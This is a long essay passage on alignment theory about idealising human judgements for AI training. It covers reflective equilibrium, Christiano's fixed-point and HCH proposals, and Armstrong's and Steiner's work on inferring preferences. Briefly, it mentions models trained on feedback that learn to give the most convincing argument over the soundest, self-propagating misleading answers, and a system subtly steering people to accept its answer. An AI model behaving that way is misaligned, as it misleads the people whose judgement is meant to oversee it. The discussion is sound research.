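David Enoch raised a different objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He compares idealising a person's responses to changing the battery in a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it more reliably. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would be no reason to change the battery. The theorists Enoch criticises hold that things are good for people because people want them. On that view, it is unclear why informed desires should count for more than ordinary ones. He suspects that these theorists idealise because relying on actual desires would lead to embarrassing conclusions, and he calls the move ad hoc.

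The comparison with the watch fits some ratings well. When Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged answers about a long passage, the right answers depended on what the passage said, and more time would have helped the evaluators check. But there is no such text to check when judging how much kindness the founder should get with her bad news.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, probably gives the best defence of the theories that Enoch attacks, although he had criticised full information himself. He argues that if a person wants something only because she has a false picture of it, she does not truly want the thing as it is. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we clean her palate between tastings and vary the order of the flavours. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and we can choose the precautions without any idea of which flavour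 she ought to prefer. The founder's vote looks similar if she took the flattering reply for an honest assessment. She was then voting for the honest assessment she thought she was reading, and telling her what the actual reply is worth lets her apply her own preference to it.

Sobel's argument justifies giving her accurate facts and an accurate imagination, but not making her desires coherent or removing a craving that she dislikes in herself, which the definitions also require. By his reasoning, a night's sleep counts as an improvement only so far as it helps her to see the two replies as they are. He says that idealisation in general loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast.

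Bernard Williams offered another reason to idealise: anyone who deliberates rationally has a general interest in being correctly informed. Sobel rejects this reason, but a version of it fits the proposal to idealise feedback rather well. The founder wants the facts taken into account, and the developer acts on her wish. The developer loses that justification with someone who would sincerely rather not know how her shop is doing. Enoch allows that theorists who openly revise our ordinary ideas about value are in a better position to defend idealising. He did not think Sobel had settled the matter, and replied to him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

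### Which conditions should count?

Even if some idealisation is justified, it is hard to say which one without deciding part of the answer in advance.

One could fix the same conditions for everybody. But even full information, which seems to favour no particular values, may lead the founder to different judgements depending on the order in which she learns things. If she hears about the three bankruptcies before she meets a thriving shopkeeper, she may see him as lucky, while in the reverse order she may see the bankrupts as careless. Presenting the information vividly is no more neutral. Loeb (1995) objects that full-information theories rest on what information would cause a person to want, and so fail to capture the thought that informed desires are better ones. The frightening story about one bankruptcy, for instance, might change what the founder wants without giving her a better reason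 to want it. Even with all the facts, she still has to decide how to weigh comfort against candour. Nor is calm clearly an improvement, since perhaps she grasps what the debt would mean only when she lies awake worrying about it.

Alternatively, the founder's present attitudes could select the conditions, as they partly do under CEV. But she may have no single view about which conditions are best, since she may believe both in sleeping on big decisions and in trusting her gut. It also isn't obvious why a wish about her desires should outrank the desires themselves. Sobel reports that Smith made this point against followers of David Hume, who hold that reason can't tell us what to want for its own sake. Smith argued that if they are right, they have no grounds for preferring a second-order desire to whichever desire is stronger. The founder can also be wrong about methods. She might approve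 of a course of reflection, see that it would end with her giving up on her friends, and reasonably take this as evidence against the course.

Asking which conditions she would choose if she were better informed brings back the regress. Her approval afterwards can't settle which conditions are better either, because a year of expert flattery could also lead her to approve.

Defenders of ideal conditions can hope that the choice of conditions matters little because most sensible ones lead to the same judgement, though whether real people's reflection works that way is an empirical question. They can also accept some vagueness about which conditions are ideal, just as we accept that some men are bald without being able to say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. If the founder would choose candour after a night's sleep, after an hour with the accountant and after a year with the mentor, a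 developer can be fairly confident of that judgement without deciding which of these conditions is ideal.

He will probably find less agreement on how blunt the candid reply should be. She may want the losses in the first line after the hour with the accountant, but want the news broken gently after the evening with the failed shopkeeper. If she endorses both meetings, her idealised judgement about tone is unsettled, and a developer who trains the assistant to be blunt has made that choice himself.

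## Can it be defined as the end point of reflection?

A developer could avoid choosing between the accountant and the failed shopkeeper by letting the founder weigh what both told her until her views stop changing. Her idealised judgement would be whatever she thinks at that point. Irving and Askell had this end point, called reflective equilibrium, in mind when they defined alignment. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has tried to define it precisely enough to serve as a machine's goal.

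### Adjusting principles and cases

Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of reasoning. We change a rule when it commits us to a conclusion we can't accept, and we drop a conclusion when it conflicts with a rule we won't give up. John Rawls extended the method to morality and named it reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Suppose the founder believes that people should always be candid, but also thinks a friend was right to praise her dying father's terrible poems. She could limit her principle to advice that someone will act on, or decide that the friend was wrong. She then tests the revised view on other cases until nothing needs changing.

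As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, Rawls let in only judgements from people who are reasonably well informed, are not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain from the result. He called these judgements "considered", whereas Christiano uses that word for the judgements a person ends up with. Rawls also discarded judgements made with hesitation, and a developer could copy him by dropping ratings that raters were unsure about. Joseph Raz objected that lack of confidence is no reason to exclude a judgement before reflection has begun. The encyclopedia's example is a man with far-right commitments who feels an uncertain attraction to equality. If he discards his uncertain judgements, he loses the ones most likely to change his mind. If the founder picks flattery easily and candour only after a struggle, dropping her hesitant ratings would remove much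 of the evidence that she values candour.

In what Rawls called narrow equilibrium, a person only fixes inconsistencies in the views she already has. In wide equilibrium, she has also considered every plausible alternative and the arguments for it, and she may end up with very different views. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach this state. He also accepted that the same person might reach different equilibria, depending on the judgements she starts with and the course her reflection takes.

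Richard Brandt objected that the method can turn a set of unfounded beliefs into a coherent fiction. This objection is serious if the aim is to find moral truths, but less so if the aim is to learn what the founder would endorse. The bigger problem for a developer is that the method leaves so much open. Peter Singer called it "close to vacuous" because it absorbs any argument or method its critics propose. T. M. Scanlon largely accepted the charge but thought this openness was a strength, since no kind of judgement gets special treatment in advance. But a programmer can't implement an instruction to revise whatever seems less plausible. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) point out in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* that philosophers have often invoked the method but almost never tried to make it formally precise.

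### An answer that survives reconsideration

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano tries to define the end point of reflection by making everything precise except the person's own reasoning. Suppose the founder has a few days to answer a question Q, such as whether to open her shop. She can run calculations, do experiments and talk to friends. She can also put any other question to an oracle, J, which answers immediately. She might ask it how many similar shops have failed, how she would cope with losing the money, or which questions she has forgotten to ask.

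Write R[J](Q) for the answer she gives to Q after those days with J. Since she can do this for any question, R turns one question-answering function, J, into another, R[J]. The second should be at least as good as the first, because she can always just repeat what J told her. If the two are the same, so that

J = R[J],

then J gives her considered judgement. She has reconsidered each question with access to her considered answers to all the others, and none of her answers has changed. Each deliberation starts from the same few days of her life, so she never gets older or wiser between questions.

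Chess shows how accurate such a function could be. Suppose someone asks the founder whether White can force a win from some position. If the game is over, she looks at the board. Otherwise, she lists the legal moves and asks J about the position after each one. On White's turn, she answers yes if at least one move leads to a win for White. On Black's turn, she answers yes if every move does. If J = R[J], all of J's answers must be correct. To see why, suppose some were wrong, and take the wrongly judged position closest to the end of the game. J would be right about every position that follows it, so the founder would judge this one correctly too, which contradicts the assumption that J = R[J] gets it wrong. Her considered judgement about chess can therefore be perfect even if she is bad at the game. The proof only works if every game must end. If positions can repeat forever, J could give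 any answer about the loop and the founder would confirm it, so she should include a move count in each question.

It isn't obvious that any J satisfies the equation. Suppose the founder always answers one particular question with the opposite of J's answer. Then no fixed answer to that question satisfies the equation, but J is allowed to answer at random. If J answers yes with probability p, she answers yes with probability 1 − p, and the two probabilities match when p = 1/2.

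The same argument works for any yes-or-no question whose answer depends only on J's answer to that question. Let r(p) be the probability that the founder says yes when J says yes with probability p. The difference r(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. Since r is continuous, r(p) = p for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to many questions at once. Christiano limits each question and each answer to a computer file of at most one gigabyte, so there are finitely many of both. The founder can consult J only finitely many times in a few days, so small changes in J's probabilities make only small changes in hers. The theorem therefore guarantees at least one J for which J = R[J].

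### More than one stable answer

The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one such J. Suppose the founder is reading a book about starting a business and has two questions: is the author reliable, and is the book right? She answers each question by checking J's answer to the other. If J's answers are both yes, hers will be too, and likewise if they are both no. Both pairs of answers survive reconsideration, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

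Independent evidence can help. Let a be her confidence that the author is reliable and b her confidence that the book is right. Suppose that her own evidence, apart from J, would put these at 0.9 and 0.2, and that she gives it a weight of only 20%. Then

a = 0.8b + 0.2 × 0.9 and b = 0.8a + 0.2 × 0.2.

The only solution is about a = 0.59 and b = 0.51. If she gave her own evidence no weight, every pair with a = b would be a solution.

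However, whether the evidence helps depends on how she uses it. Suppose J answers only yes or no, and she says yes whenever her combined confidence is above one half. If J says yes to both, her confidence comes to 0.98 and 0.84, so she says yes to both. If J says no to both, her confidence comes to 0.18 and 0.04, so she says no to both. With the same evidence as before, there are again two stable pairs of answers.

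Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, raised this problem in the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He asked what the fixed points look like and whether a practical approximation would lead to the right one. Christiano agreed that there is a class of solutions when questions can depend on each other in circles. He said that if one solution is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer". One remedy is to let the founder consult J only about questions simpler than the one she is answering, as in chess with a move count. But real questions about trust are often circular, since we judge sources by their claims and claims by their sources.

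### A predictor in place of the oracle

Nobody has an oracle like J, so Christiano's essay replaces it with a prediction algorithm, which he assumes to be extremely good. The algorithm reads a log of past questions and answers and predicts the next entry. When someone asks a question, the system usually gives the predicted answer straight away, which takes no human effort.

In 1% of cases, chosen at random, it also starts a training round. It generates another question, and the founder spends a few days answering it, consulting the predictor as her oracle if she wants. Her answer then goes into the log. If the predictor is perfect, it always predicts what she would say after consulting it, which is the condition J = R[J]. Even 1% is a lot of work. A system that answers 1,000 questions a day would need about ten deliberations a day, and if each takes three days, that adds about thirty days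 of work every day. Christiano thinks similar tricks could reduce the work further.

In Christiano's first version, the training questions are random strings of text. He explains that this fails because nearly all such strings are gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that makes sense. Also, if the founder flipped 100,000 coins to generate a question and got a sensible one about scientific method, she would reasonably suspect that something odd was going on and might answer differently. Christiano links this to problems that Slepnev and Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, had found in an earlier definition of his.

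His second version trains the predictor to predict both the founder's answers and which questions tend to come up. After each training round, the system tosses a coin to decide whether to log the training question with the founder's answer, or a question that someone put to the oracle during the round, with no answer. It then draws new training questions from the predictor's guesses about what will be asked. If those guesses are good, the founder practises on the kinds of question the system faces, including the smaller ones she asks along the way.

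This helps much less with rare questions. If one request in a million asks a certain type of question, an answer to that type would be logged only about once in every 200 million requests, because 1% of requests start a training round and half of those rounds log an answer. Some of the rarest questions may also be the most important, such as whether to give the system control that nobody can take back. Christiano's answer depends on the predictor being good enough to generalise from other cases. He was optimistic that a weaker predictor could still give reasonable results, but said this would take many new ideas.

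### One long reflection or many short ones

Christiano had proposed a more extreme version of reflection in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process that would work out the right goal for an AI, instead of stating the goal directly. Coherent extrapolated volition is another example. In Christiano's version, the programmers take a mathematical model of one person's brain and define an imaginary setting in which that person has an unlimited computer and as long as she likes to think. She then produces a number between 0 and 1, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. She could, for instance, spend centuries working out standards for how well our world is going, then have the computer score it by them.

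The AI needs to reason about what this process would produce, but it doesn't need to run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰", which is easy to state and very hard to compute. Christiano claimed that the proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that didn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

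HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", divides the work among many short deliberations instead. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. So he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. This is the equation J = R[J] again, pictured as a tree of people. Christiano first posted the idea in 2016 and called it the best precise account he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

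One commenter asked how such a tree ever produces an answer. If each Hugh passes his question on unchanged, it never does. Another replied that Hugh should answer a question if he can, and otherwise split it into easier ones. To prove a theorem, he finds three smaller results that together prove it and gives one to each of three copies, who may split them further. The answers then come back up the tree. If the founder used HCH to choose between the two replies, she might ask one copy whether the sums are right and another how she usually takes bad news, and then combine their answers.

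Slepnev asked what the tree could do if it had ten levels and each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that copies of someone who knew no calculus might get as far as general relativity, provided they could also pass each other pointers to longer pieces of work. He admitted that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 days of work, or about three million years, but nobody in it works for more than a day. Slepnev doubted the guess because a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. They disagreed about whether people can break hard problems into pieces that each make sense to someone who hasn't seen the whole.

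Nobody can build the full tree, so Christiano defines versions that one could build:

- A prediction algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. This is much easier than predicting what the full tree would say, though the answers will generally be worse.
- A learning algorithm tries to produce the answer that a person will rate most highly after consulting it. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the rater can ask the system for help before she gives her rating.
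- Traders in a market bet on what a person will say after she has seen the market's own prediction.

To settle the market, a developer could presumably have the founder deliberate on a random few of the questions and pay the traders according to her answers. But the circularity remains, because if the traders know that she tends to defer to the market, a prediction that the book is right can be self-fulfilling, and so can a prediction that it is wrong.

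None of these versions can be more capable than the algorithm or the traders behind it. They may be less capable, because a cautious person will refuse to act on advice she can't check. Christiano saw a tension, because the same caution also makes the answers more likely to reflect her interests.

### Is the person capable enough?

Extra deliberation doesn't much help someone who doesn't know how to use it. Christiano's example in the Arbital essay is a four-year-old asked about political economy. Even with an oracle that gave her considered answers to all other questions, she would probably do no better than her first reaction, because she wouldn't think to ask it anything useful. She would also play chess badly. An adult might say that the process was fine and the child just wasn't clever enough to carry it out, and someone much wiser than us might say the same about our attempts.

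Christiano replies that there may be a threshold of ability above which the process works for almost any question. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and, given a few days, has time to use the answer. He concedes that his own answers would be no good either if he had only a few seconds. If there is no such threshold, our considered judgement will contain mistakes we can't see, but he still expects it to be much wiser than our present views.

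The chess example supports the threshold only for questions that break down into parts a person can check. The founder's question about her losses breaks down into prices, rents and sales. The question of how gently to tell her seems harder to break down. She can ask a thousand smaller questions about tone, but she may have to answer each with the same sensibility she started with. Her considered judgement about tone may then be little better than her first one, although it would be more consistent.

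### Harmful answers that keep themselves going

Christiano imagines an answer, V, that works like a virus. Anyone who reads V while working on a question gives V as the answer. If J answers every question with V, then so does everyone who consults J, and J = R[J] holds. A more ordinary version would be a persuasive ideology whose first teaching is that its critics can't be trusted.

Christiano thinks the extreme case is unlikely, because a person can answer some questions without consulting anyone and would hardly answer those with V. He worries more about searches. If the founder asks J for the best argument for opening the shop, J may find the most convincing argument instead of the soundest, as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiments learned to do on a small scale. He proposes checking everything. For example, before looking at an answer, the founder can ask whether there is any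 reason to think that reading it would mislead her.

But these checks rely on J too. Christiano compares the situation to computing with unreliable parts, where error correction works only if it removes more errors than it adds. Suppose each deliberation draws on ten earlier answers and goes wrong 1% of the time even when all ten are right. If each wrong earlier answer has a 5% chance of making the new answer wrong, the share of wrong answers settles at about 2% over many rounds. If the chance is 20%, the share climbs to about 84%. So a fairly modest difference in how well people catch mistakes can decide whether the process works.

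Christiano's intuition is that careful people would be on the good side of this line. My figures for the spread of errors assume that mistakes are independent. This favours his view, because an answer that is good at fooling people might get past every check in the same way. If no amount of scrutiny is enough, he would allow only questions that don't depend on each other in circles. That removes self-supporting answers but makes the method less powerful, and a single misleading answer could still spread up from the bottom of the tree.

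### Would the imagined person still speak for the real one?

The 2012 proposal depends on a person in a strange position, and commenters on Christiano's *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* questioned whether her conclusions would be worth following. One said that someone shut in a box for a lifetime to answer a moral question might become ill or resentful and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that, with an unlimited computer, she could first build herself a pleasant place to live and a community to work with. The commenter answered that she might then never get round to the question, and that small early choices about her surroundings could greatly change how her thinking developed. Christiano had himself noted that she would soon realise she was hypothetical, which might change her views on how much hypothetical people matter.

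Wei Dai took that worry further, suggesting that if people's real values are largely selfish, the imagined people might direct the AI to benefit themselves instead of the living person they were modelled on. A copy of the founder who has spent centuries in a separate world may not care much about a shop she will never own.

Dai also doubted that an AI could learn anything useful from such an abstract definition. If the programmers replaced the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but that nobody can feasibly turn back into it, the definition would still pick out the same person, because her imaginary computer could try every possibility. We would still be confident that she'd disapprove of torture, but an AI that had only the code could not work this out. Christiano's essay had suggested that an AI that couldn't work this out itself could notice how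 well humans predict one another and rely on their understanding, or ask them. Dai thought it implausible that the AI could model a human usefully with its initial computing power, and wondered how anyone could answer its questions without a formal definition of torture. Language models have weakened that last point, since they can discuss torture in ordinary words, but predicting what someone would conclude after centuries alone with a computer is still a very different task. Christiano later preferred definitions that rely on people living in the real world, partly because an AI should find them easier to predict.

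Slepnev reported another objection in *An argument against indirect normativity* and wrote that Christiano had agreed it was serious. Slepnev withheld the details because they touched on a subject the forum had banned, so outsiders can't fully assess the objection. Several replies discussed blackmail, in which another agent gains influence over the AI by making threats. One participant argued that the imagined researchers could notice any such danger that we can, and could refuse to bargain until they understood it.

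HCH and the Arbital proposal avoid some of this strangeness, because each deliberation lasts only days and the founder remains recognisably herself. But neither includes a check on whether she regards the process as an improvement. She might approve of every step, since each consists of consulting someone just like her, and still not accept the verdict of a billion copies as her own. She could ask J whether to trust the process, but asking J whether J is reliable is as circular as her question about the author, and both yes and no may be stable answers.

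## How can people's own meta-preferences decide what counts as an improvement?

The founder wants hard truths, thinks she cares too much about praise, and believes that bad news can sometimes wait until morning. These views about good judgement are meta-preferences, and a system could use them to correct her ratings in the way she would choose. But it would first have to learn what they are, and it couldn't do that from her behaviour alone.

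### What her choices leave open

A system that uses the founder's behaviour to infer what she wants has to allow for her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. A *reward function*, R, represents what she wants by scoring each action she could take in each situation. A *planner*, p, turns those wants into a *policy*, π, which lists what she does in every situation. The planner includes all her skill, haste and bias. A pair (p, R) explains her behaviour if p(R) = π.

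Suppose she picks the flattering reply every evening. At least four explanations fit:

- She likes flattery and picks what she likes.
- She hates flattery and always picks what she hates most.
- She has no wishes at all, and picks flattery automatically.
- She wants candour, but her craving for praise wins when she is tired.

Most people would take the first or the last of these seriously and laugh at the other two. But the system can't rule any of them out by watching her for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the system had a complete description of what she would do in every possible situation, any reward function would fit her behaviour when paired with some planner.

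When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Suppose the shortest program for the founder's whole policy takes a million bits. Every explanation that fits must be at least about that long, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces the policy. The silly explanations are barely longer. "Score whatever she does as 1 and everything else as 0, then have her pick the highest score" might add 100 bits. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strongly each of her biases acts and when, which might add 10,000. If every extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the silly one is 2 to the power of 9,900 times as probable as the sensible one.

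The bit counts are invented, and Armstrong and Mindermann only argue that sensible explanations are longer. They do not prove it. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But another part of their result needs no claim about how long the sensible explanation is. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative. Then

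(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

So if a system found the right explanation of the founder, an explanation in which she wants the exact opposite would fit equally well and be about as simple. If the system assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does for her, she might have a reward function on which it falls short by at least half the maximum possible amount.

Developers who train reward models avoid the problem by assuming that people mostly pick what they prefer. With that assumption, the Bradley–Terry formula turns a 70% vote for flattery into a score gap of 0.85 in flattery's favour. If developers instead assumed that people mostly pick what they like less, the same votes would give a gap of −0.85.

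Asking the founder directly doesn't fully solve the problem either, because her answers are also behaviour, and someone has to decide how much weight to give them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions *normative assumptions*. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about what somebody wants and where they are going wrong. They doubt that a system can simply adopt a person's own view of their errors, because that view can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Language models probably pick up many of our shared assumptions from human writing, which makes the sillier explanations less of a danger in practice, but the founder may not hold the assumptions that most people share.

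### Someone who is still finding out what she likes

The founder may also choose badly because she is new to asking an assistant for advice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning, which depends on how that person learns.

Suppose first that the founder's choices get steadily better, so that the average amount she loses by not picking the best option shrinks to zero. The observer can then find out which option is best by assuming it is the one she picked last, but he can't find out how much better it is. If she chooses the candid reply every time, candour may be worth 1 to her and flattery 0, or each may be worth ½, and she loses nothing in either case. These two sets of scores are about 0.71 apart, so any guess is at least 0.35 away from one of them, however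 long he watches. The size of the difference matters to a developer who has to trade candour against something else, such as brevity.

Now suppose that she never becomes a perfect chooser. She picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its value to her, as she currently sees it), and her view of the values gradually becomes accurate. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an added number, β, for how reliably she picks what she thinks is better. Here the observer can recover the gaps between the values by counting her choices, because how often she picks the worse option shows how close it is to the better one. Her early mistakes matter less as the choices add up, though he learns slowly about options she rarely picks.

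So a person who keeps making mistakes can reveal more about her values than one who has stopped. But the observer has to know β. If the founder settles at 70% flattery, the gap is 0.85 when β = 1 and only 0.42 when β = 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that she has fixed values and gets closer to them over time, but whether the founder has fixed values about candour is something a developer would like to find out. Their proofs show how much can be learned about values once someone has made a normative assumption, so they don't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

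### Building values out of partial preferences

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong tried to supply the missing assumptions by looking at what goes on in a person's head. He starts with the *partial preference*, which compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. If the founder imagines a kind reply and a harsh one and prefers the kind one, she has a partial preference for kindness. Armstrong chooses to treat these as her real preferences, though he grants that no fact about the world requires this. His choice avoids the earlier result because two people who behave identically may still imagine things differently.

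Nobody can yet read such pictures off a brain, so in practice someone has to ask, and a question can create the preference it asks about. In an earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong imagines a person who has never thought about liposuction. This person will oppose it if the description begins "lazy people can cheat by" and approve if it begins "efficient people can optimise by". He proposed averaging over many futures in which people form their views without interference from the AI. The 2019 agenda instead uses short hypothetical questions that need no long and possibly slanted description, and it gives less weight to answers about very strange situations. The questioner also has to respect meta-preferences about influence itself, such as a wish never to hear a sales pitch.

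The system then weights each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it. It also needs a common scale to add preferences up. In *Synthesising divergent preferences* (2019), Armstrong takes the best and worst outcomes the person could achieve by the standard of one preference, and treats the difference as one unit. A commenter objected that two people who differ only in how much they can achieve would then end up with different values. Armstrong replied that the scale is meant to measure how much a preference gains when the person goes from working against it to working for it, so it counts everything the person can bring about.

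At the next step, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Armstrong arranges them in levels, and each can refer only to levels below its own. The system starts at the top level, combines the preferences there, uses the result to adjust the weights on the next level, and works its way down. A higher-level preference doesn't automatically win, so if the founder has only a vague wish to be tougher, it need not overrule her strong love of kindness. She may also have meta-preferences about the method, for instance that simple principles should get extra weight. Armstrong allows this but would not let her demand that the final result be simple, since that would dictate the outcome instead of the method.

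Finally, the system combines everything into a *utility function*, which gives each way the world could go a single score. Human preferences don't look much like this, but Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects a self-modifying AI to keep such a goal stable, and because it is easier to apply in new situations. He adds most preferences together by weight. For those that make people who they are, he suggests something closer to taking the lowest score. Suppose the founder sees herself as both honest and loyal. Adding the scores would favour a life that scores 10 for honesty and 0 for loyalty over one that scores 4 for each, while counting only the lowest score would favour the second life.

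Armstrong's method corrects only errors of fact and whatever the person herself disapproves of. If the founder wants praise because she wrongly believes it will make her a better saleswoman, the system keeps her wish to sell well and drops her wish for praise. Armstrong acknowledges that a bigoted person will get a bigoted utility function. He also denies that the result is a reflective equilibrium, since the method makes people's preferences more consistent only if they want to be more consistent.

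The design still contains many choices that nobody in particular has endorsed. Armstrong's worked example is someone with vague and conflicting views about whether a huge population of barely happy people could be better than a small, flourishing one. The system predicts how this person would react to some well-known arguments. Armstrong admits that he picked those arguments because he and many philosophers find them salient, and that it matters whether the system settles the person's preferences before or after they hear them.

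### When two meta-preferences disagree

In an earlier proposal, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong let higher levels overrule lower ones completely. Something counted as a bias only if the person, at some level, regarded it as one. He illustrated the levels with a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when offered apple or blueberry. When the waitress comes back and says there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Many people would not want to choose like this. They have a meta-preference that an option they don't take should not affect their choice between the others.

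But suppose someone at a dinner takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to look greedy. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium one. If another guest takes the large slice first, she takes the small one. Her choice between small and medium depends on a slice she was never going to eat, yet most of us would say she did nothing wrong. Here people would side with her choice over the principle that such a slice shouldn't matter, and that is a preference one level further up.

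The founder's case can go wrong in the same way. Suppose flattery has a weight of 0.7 for her and candour 0.4, so the system gives her the flattering reply. She also believes that praise should count at only 30% of its natural weight. This cuts flattery to 0.21, so the system gives her the candid reply instead. But she also believes that comfort should count in full after a bad day. Today was a bad day, so flattery returns to 0.7 and the system gives her the flattering reply again.

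That result comes from applying the exception last. If the system applies it first, flattery stays at 0.7 until the discount cuts it to 0.21. The founder hasn't specified the order, or whether "in full" means "ignore the discount" or only "no further cut". If it means "no further cut", the system multiplies 0.7 by 0.3 and by 1, so the order makes no difference. If the system instead treats the discount and the exception as competing preferences on the same level, it might average them, weighting each by how strongly she holds it.

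| How the system combines the two | Weight of flattery | Winning reply |
|---|---|---|
| Discount first, exception last | 0.70 | Flattering |
| Exception first, discount last | 0.21 | Candid |
| Multiply by 0.3 and by 1, in either order | 0.21 | Candid |
| Average them, with equal strength | 0.46 | Flattering |
| Average them, with the discount three times as strong | 0.33 | Candid |

The founder's exception may not override her general rule, even though we read most instructions that way. She may have adopted the discount because of her bad days, when she is most likely to fall for praise. Similarly, a smoker who asks a friend to hide his cigarettes doesn't want them back on the evening he begs for them. To choose between these readings, the system needs a preference from the next level up, about which of her wishes it should follow on a bad day, and she may never have formed one. Opinions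 differ on whether most people have any preferences beyond the second level, and people probably settle such conflicts by mood and by what their friends think.

Armstrong tried to avoid choosing an order. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he puts all of a person's values in every possible order. In each order, a value starts with its own weight, then gains or loses weight according to whether the values ahead of it endorse it. The system then averages the results over all the orders. This treats every order alike, but it also weakens meta-preferences that nothing opposes. Suppose the founder's only meta-preference is to discount praise, and that this deducts 0.49 from flattery's starting weight of 0.7. The discount comes before flattery in half of the orders, so flattery gets 0.21 in those and 0.7 in the rest. The average is about 0.46, which still exceeds candour's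 0.4, so she would get the flattering reply even though she had asked the system to discount praise. Armstrong offered the rule as a workable way to stop values from endorsing each other in circles, and claimed no deeper insight for it.

A developer can often make the conflict matter less by looking for a reply that largely satisfies both preferences because, as Armstrong points out, preferences are rarely complete opposites. Suppose a reply states the losses plainly but in a warm tone, and gives the founder 80% of the comfort of flattery and 90% of the value of candour. With flattery at full weight, it scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.92, against 0.7 for pure flattery. With flattery at 0.21, it scores 0.53, against 0.4 for the blunt reply. It therefore scores highest whichever meta-preference the system applies last. This won't help when no compromise exists, for example when she asks for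 a plain yes or no on whether to sign a lease tonight.

Many people also have a meta-preference that no weighting can satisfy. They dislike being told what they want, and would reject any answer a machine gave them about their own values. Armstrong called this the "You're not the boss of me!" problem and was unsure how much it mattered. He reasoned that if somebody would object equally to every answer, the objection gives no reason to choose one over another. In 2019 he suggested involving people in building the answer so that they would feel it was theirs. He also wondered whether a system whose answer was known to be safe might subtly steer people towards accepting it. If it did, the founder's approval would no longer be evidence that she regards the change as an improvement.

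### No true values to recover

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, shares much of Armstrong's outlook but distrusts his method. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he warns that people's statements about how to reason often "would be disastrous if implemented". If a system asks for such statements one at a time and builds them into its method, each further level adds another chance of error. The founder's discount is a mild example. She may have thought of 30% on the spot, and a system that took the figure literally would also apply it where she may not have intended, such as to her wedding speeches.

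Steiner himself thinks there are no true values for an AI system to recover, a view he sums up in *Goodhart*, the last essay of a series. On his view, a person is a physical system, and preferences belong to the models we use to understand her. More than one model can fit the same person. For example, we can describe a reluctant addict as wanting heroin or as not wanting it, while agreeing on every fact about his behaviour and his brain. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect this, since they show that we can't tell from behaviour which explanation is right. Steiner goes further and denies that any one explanation has to be right.

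The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. Applied to AI, it usually means that a system pursuing an imperfect copy of our values will bring about outcomes that are bad by our true values. Steiner's account has no true values, so he has to restate the danger. A system that pushes very hard to satisfy one model of a person's values will often do badly by other reasonable models of them. For example, suppose there are ten models of someone's taste in food. A strange meal scores 2 out of 10 on nine of them and 1,000 on the last. The average is about 102, so a system that used averages would serve the meal. Steiner thinks the system should treat such a disagreement as a warning and keep to situations in which the models roughly agree. Averaging might be right if one of the models were true and we were merely unsure which.

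The system still has to pick its models, and Steiner proposes that it should model people as they want to be modelled. So it should treat the founder's clicks on flattery as lapses or take them at face value, whichever she prefers.

This looks circular. To learn how the founder wants to be modelled, the system has to interpret what she says and does, which already requires a model of her. Suppose it starts by treating her clicks as evidence of what she wants and discounting her words. If she tells it to go by her words, it discounts that too, and when she clicks on flattery again, it infers that she is happy with its approach. If it had started by relying on her words, it would have accepted the same instruction and kept relying on them. Each starting point confirms itself, just as the founder's trust in her business book and her trust in its author could reinforce each other.

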